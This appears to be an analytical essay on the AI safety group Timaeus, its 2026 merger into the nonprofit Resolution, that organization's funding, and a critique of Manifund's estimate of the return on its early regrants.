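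MATS, where Hoogland had started, became another route into Timaeus. MATS's *Developmental Interpretability* lists a stream of research projects with Timaeus, and both Hoogland and Murfet served as mentors. The team also mentored through Athena and ERA. By April 2026 Timaeus was offering to speed up the hiring process for strong candidates from earlier rounds, including people who had applied to it through MATS. Watching someone do research for months gives a mentor much better evidence than an interview does, but this helps only people who get into the program.

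### Who did what

At the launch, Murfet was research director and Hoogland executive director. Van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. Murfet still worked at the University of Melbourne. He had long supervised students and run an academic group, but he wrote at the time that building a scientific institution was much harder, and that his university colleagues could help with only part of it. He asked for introductions to people who had run research groups spread across several countries.

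In early 2025 Murfet gave up his university post to direct research at Timaeus, as he recounts in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. Timaeus gained more of his time, but he had guided its work from the beginning, so the move eased the shortage of senior researchers less than it might seem. Timaeus was also looking for a research lead in January 2025, and was still open to hiring one in April 2026.

That spring Timaeus also started a fellowship for tenured faculty and other senior researchers who wanted to contribute while keeping their positions. Murfet had worked in much the same way for his first year and a half. Under this arrangement, established scientists don't have to give up secure jobs to work with an organization that depends on short grants.

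Van Wingerden's job changed the most. In January 2025 he was still director of operations and finances. In May, Timaeus advertised a post covering almost exactly that work, including budgets, contractor payments, visas, retreats and relations with fiscal sponsors. By August he was director of engineering, a role that better suited a former chief technology officer. By then the team needed someone to lead the engineers building infrastructure for experiments on models with up to about 100 billion parameters.

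By January 2026, engineers reported to van Wingerden, and scientists reported to Murfet or their project lead. Hoogland remained executive director, but MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* describes him as leading several research projects and helping with outreach and operations. Gietelink Oldenziel does not appear in the later hiring rounds, so it is unclear who took over strategy.

The shortage of computing power is harder to track because Timaeus published budgets for individual projects but no overall figure. Two years after naming the problem, it was working on models with up to 20 billion parameters, so computing power was evidently less of an obstacle. Larger grants must have helped, as did the team's more efficient sampling.

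By April 2026 Timaeus had about 20 people. AI research assistants wrote code, ran experiments and produced theoretical calculations, doing much of the work that Timaeus had hired its first human assistants to do. The team now considered checking this work the main bottleneck, and compared it to supervising graduate students. In 2023 Timaeus had looked for programmers who could learn the theory as they went, but it now preferred people who could direct research they had not done themselves and judge whether it was correct.

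## The 2026 merger into Resolution and what early donors can claim

In June 2026, two months after its last hiring round, Timaeus joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new nonprofit called Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) described Sequent's plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. The founders then learned that a friend had launched a formal verification start-up with the same name about a month before them, so they renamed the nonprofit Resolution two weeks after its launch.

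Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus: Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. Gietelink Oldenziel was not among the seven. The other three came from the institute. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau belonged to its alignment team, which ran a £30 million research fund.

Timaeus had about 20 people, and the new organization planned to have 40 to 80 within two years, many of them in Berkeley. To keep some of the advantages of small teams, the founders divided it into semi-independent research divisions. Each division's director has wide freedom over its research, culture and hiring, and reports to Irving.

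### Why the founders wanted something bigger

In Resolution's launch post, the founders wrote that before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they wanted reasons to expect it to be safe. AI companies mostly find problems in their models and fix them, which gives little warning of when the fixes will stop working. Resolution would instead look for theoretical grounds, such as a proof that a training method makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare given enough data and training time. The founders hoped to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training closer to those assumptions. They did not expect to prove it for real neural networks, and they admitted that each of their research bets could fail.

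They also wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, which would include Timaeus, had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. They thought small groups would struggle to do so within two or three years because it would take heavy engineering and a great deal of automated research. AI agents could now run experiments and do some serious mathematics, but people still had to build the tools and checks that separate real progress from plausible mistakes. Several research teams could share that work, and theory would help with the checking because a false result would have to pass both a mathematical and an experimental test.

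Security was another cost the organizations could share by merging. The founders expected AI companies to keep some of their best models from general release for long periods, and to give access only to outsiders who could protect the models. Automated research also uses a lot of computing power. The founders wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and at least ten times more later, and they thought one large organization could raise this money more easily than several small ones.

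Their last reason was that each research area filled a gap in the other. SLT might show when to intervene during training, but it can't determine what behavior to aim for. The institute's researchers worked on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In one version, two models debate a question before a judge. Scalable oversight can supply the aim, but it may fail depending on what the models have learned.

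Irving gave 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with a podcast, an example from OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Some debaters won with long, false arguments in which neither side could locate the mistake, so an honest opponent could only say that something seemed wrong. Irving said the problem still had no good solution. Whether it arises in practice depends partly on what kinds of reasoning a model can do easily, and that is a question for learning theory.

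The founders worried that separate organizations would exchange ideas too slowly. Sharing results every six months would allow only a few exchanges if superintelligence arrived in a few years. They cited their own experience of working together as a main motive for the merger, but the published record of that collaboration is mixed. The institute funded Timaeus's paper on compressibility, but their joint evaluation project never appeared. The case for sharing security and engineering is easier to accept, because each team pays less when more teams split the costs.

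### Why they stayed outside the AI companies

Joining an AI company would have solved the problems of security and access to models, and let the researchers see how frontier systems are trained. The founders decided against it because, if they found only evidence that alignment is very hard, they wanted to be free to say so loudly. They also thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work on current models would narrow their own research in the same way.

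Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies, once rather dismissive of theory, now said they wanted to do it but still were not. He has already used the freedom to speak, answering "Now" when asked about the right time to slow down AI development.

### The costs of the merger

The founders conceded that the field was short of experienced researchers who could help start organizations, and that Resolution might worsen the shortage by hiring them. They also did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentorship, and acknowledged that this could reduce those people's opportunities.

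This was a sharp change for an organization that had grown by training newcomers. Hoogland would probably not have qualified for a job at Resolution when he was a newcomer in 2022. The founders said that new ideas would be especially valuable once AI could do much of the routine research, and that healthy fields have got many of their new ideas from contact between generations. They hoped other organizations would create posts for younger researchers. They also said they would publish openly by default and advocate for smaller groups with funders.

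The policy has since softened a little. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he was joining with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They study the basic theory of minds and decision-making, in a tradition associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They plan to hire interns and junior researchers later. MATS also lists Holness-Tofts as a mentor for aspiring founders (*Alex Holness-Tofts*).

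In his announcement, Gillen wrote that his team's work, like most AI safety research, would probably be of little use if superintelligence came soon, and that slowing or stopping the race toward it was generally a higher priority. He had worried that Resolution's work on automation might speed up AI progress, but his best guess was that it would avoid such research. He added that joining did not mean endorsing everything else the organization did. Resolution was evidently willing to hire people who publicly disagreed with its plan, which is a good early sign for the independence it promised its divisions.

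### The grant and the first six months

Soon after the name change, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The base includes a small budget for regrants to outside researchers, so Resolution can now make the kind of grant that Timaeus started with.

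Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls this its largest AI safety grant ever. The grant is almost as large as the $168 million Coefficient Giving committed to all its technical AI safety, security and field-building work in 2024. That total rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expected it to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It had also begun to make larger grants to others, including more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, another safety organization.

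Pay rose too. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an operations job at Resolution for $198,000, while Timaeus had offered its director of operations $135,000 the year before. According to an AI-written summary of the job, Resolution aimed to grow to more than 60 staff in six months, much faster than the launch plan. Resolution was also looking for philosophers, with a deadline of September 30.

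In August, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, at a conference. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond today's institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signaled strong disagreement. gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript* on November 14. Resolution was then five months old, and it was too early to judge it by its research.

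### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund measured its success by estimating what its regrantors' $143,000 would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and they had bought shares in 2023. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023. That is a 53-fold return, which would make the $143,000 worth $7.6 million. By this estimate, one regrant was worth more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

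The calculation treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that the organization sells the same fraction of itself in every round. The organization's value is then proportional to the money it raises, so dividing one year's total by an earlier year's shows how much the value has grown.

But the 2023 donors' share would shrink, because each later round creates new shares. If each round sold 10%, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would leave the first donors with 0.9³, or about 73%, of their original fraction, worth about $5.6 million. Counting only the base grant, and not the conditional $52 million that Resolution might never receive, the return is 36 times, or about $5.15 million, just under Manifund's whole budget.

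In the table, only the first row is Manifund's own calculation.

| Money counted | Credit to Timaeus | Dilution | Return | Value of $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grant, $160M | 20% | None | 53 times | $7.6M |
| Base grant, $108M | 20% | None | 36 times | $5.15M |
| Full grant, $160M | 20% | 10% in each of 3 years | 39 times | $5.6M |
| Base grant, $108M | 20% | 10% in each of 3 years | 26 times | $3.8M |
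| Full grant, $160M | 50% | None | 133 times | $19.1M |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, $3.5M | 100% | None | 6 times | $0.8M |

The share of credit matters more than either correction. Manifund considers a 20% share conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for a new organization led by Irving and does not mention Timaeus. As late as November 2025, Kidd, one of the original four regrantors, listed Timaeus among the "less-influential research orgs" in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Manifund's 20% is a reasonable guess, but so are much higher and lower figures.

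The last row applies the same method to the year before the merger, using the amounts Manifund gives for Coefficient Giving's grants, and shows a return of about 6 times. Almost all of the rest appeared in 2026, when Timaeus joined with Irving's team and its main funder was giving far more than before. A real investor would be entitled to profit from both, but the increase is much weaker as evidence that the regrantors had recognized unusual researchers in 2023.

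### Money raised and safety achieved

A start-up's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, and its customers eventually show whether those investors were right, but alignment research has no such test. A commenter on Kidd's essay similarly wrote that AI safety organizations lack the help of market forces and so depend more on their founders' judgment. The $160 million is evidence that one funder had great confidence in Resolution's team and plans, but not that SLT has made any AI system safer. Coefficient Giving itself describes the amount it gives as a proxy and says its real aim is progress on the problems.

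Judging early donors by later grants could also distort their choices. A reader of Manifund's post suggested that when a large funder supports an organization, part of the grant should repay the small funder who funded it first. That would help with what Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back, hoping another will pay. But it would also reward small donors for guessing what Coefficient Giving will fund, and they might neglect good work that it was likely to turn down.

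Several parties can claim credit for the same success. By Manifund's arithmetic, Jaan Tallinn's $455,400 through SFF would be worth about $24 million, and MATS also lists Timaeus among its achievements. According to the answer about Timaeus in a 2024 MATS alumni survey, something like its agenda would probably have existed anyway, but "we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

The regrantors' best claim is also that they saved time. Austin Chen of Manifund recalls in Richardson's review that regrantors thought Timaeus was obviously good but were unsure whose budget should pay for it. That supports Richardson's view that the money would probably have come anyway, but somewhat later. Manifund argues that even three months can matter a great deal, because one forecast gives the leading AI company only a three-month lead when it fully automates AI research. But it is unclear how much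 of a head start gained in 2023 remained by 2026.

### One success among 201 projects

Manifund argues that because a few grants produce most of the value, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." This is partly right, because one grant can do enough good to justify the cost of the whole program, even if all the others failed. But a donor deciding whether to give now needs to know how often the regrantors find such grants, and that requires counting the failures too.

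Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. If each project had a 1 in 200 chance of a success like Timaeus's, regardless of who chose it, the chance of at least one such success among the 201 would be nearly two in three. A single success is therefore weak evidence of the regrantors' skill.

Manifund cites other successes. Joel Becker gave $7,200 for five weeks of research by Rob Long, who went on to found Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems and has raised more than $2 million. Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, through the program, and AI companies now use its tools to study the inside of models. Manifund estimates a return of about 10 times on $335,000 for Apollo Research, but considers this case less exciting because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere. These examples make pure luck a less likely explanation,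 but they come from a list of the best grants, which Manifund chose after asking an AI system to rank them all in retrospect.

Richardson's earlier review included three regrants that he thought fitted the program poorly. Epoch AI, an established research organization, received $200,000 for a confidential benchmark that Richardson feared might speed up AI progress. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. The three grants totaled nearly four times what Timaeus received.

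None of the three grants was a clear failure. Hendrycks objected that his project was only weeks old, and Gleave still supported his grant. Chen noticed that such grants tended to be large and made by one very busy regrantor to an organization that already had plenty of money. Timaeus was new and had four backers, so it was a better use of the program, whatever happened later. It would be most useful to compare Timaeus with the other small, early grants to unknown researchers, especially those that led to nothing, but Manifund's two reviews concentrate on successes and large grants.

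The figures on MATS alumni have a similar gap. In 2025 MATS reported that 10% of alumni who graduated before that year had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active, and it repeated the figure in 2026. Kidd gives the same percentage for founders of "orgs or teams", a looser category. The percentage counts people, so several may have founded the same organization. It also leaves out start-ups that closed, so it cannot show how many failed. An analysis of a 2025 alumni survey by MATS has no separate results for founders, and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

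Kidd gave $15,000 to Catalyze Impact, an AI safety incubator that he advised without pay. He wrote on Manifund that many MATS participants were interested in founding an organization, but that most had no entrepreneurial experience and little access to suitable co-founders. Hoogland had start-up experience and three co-founders with complementary skills, so the success of Timaeus probably makes a typical MATS graduate's odds of succeeding as a founder look better than they are.
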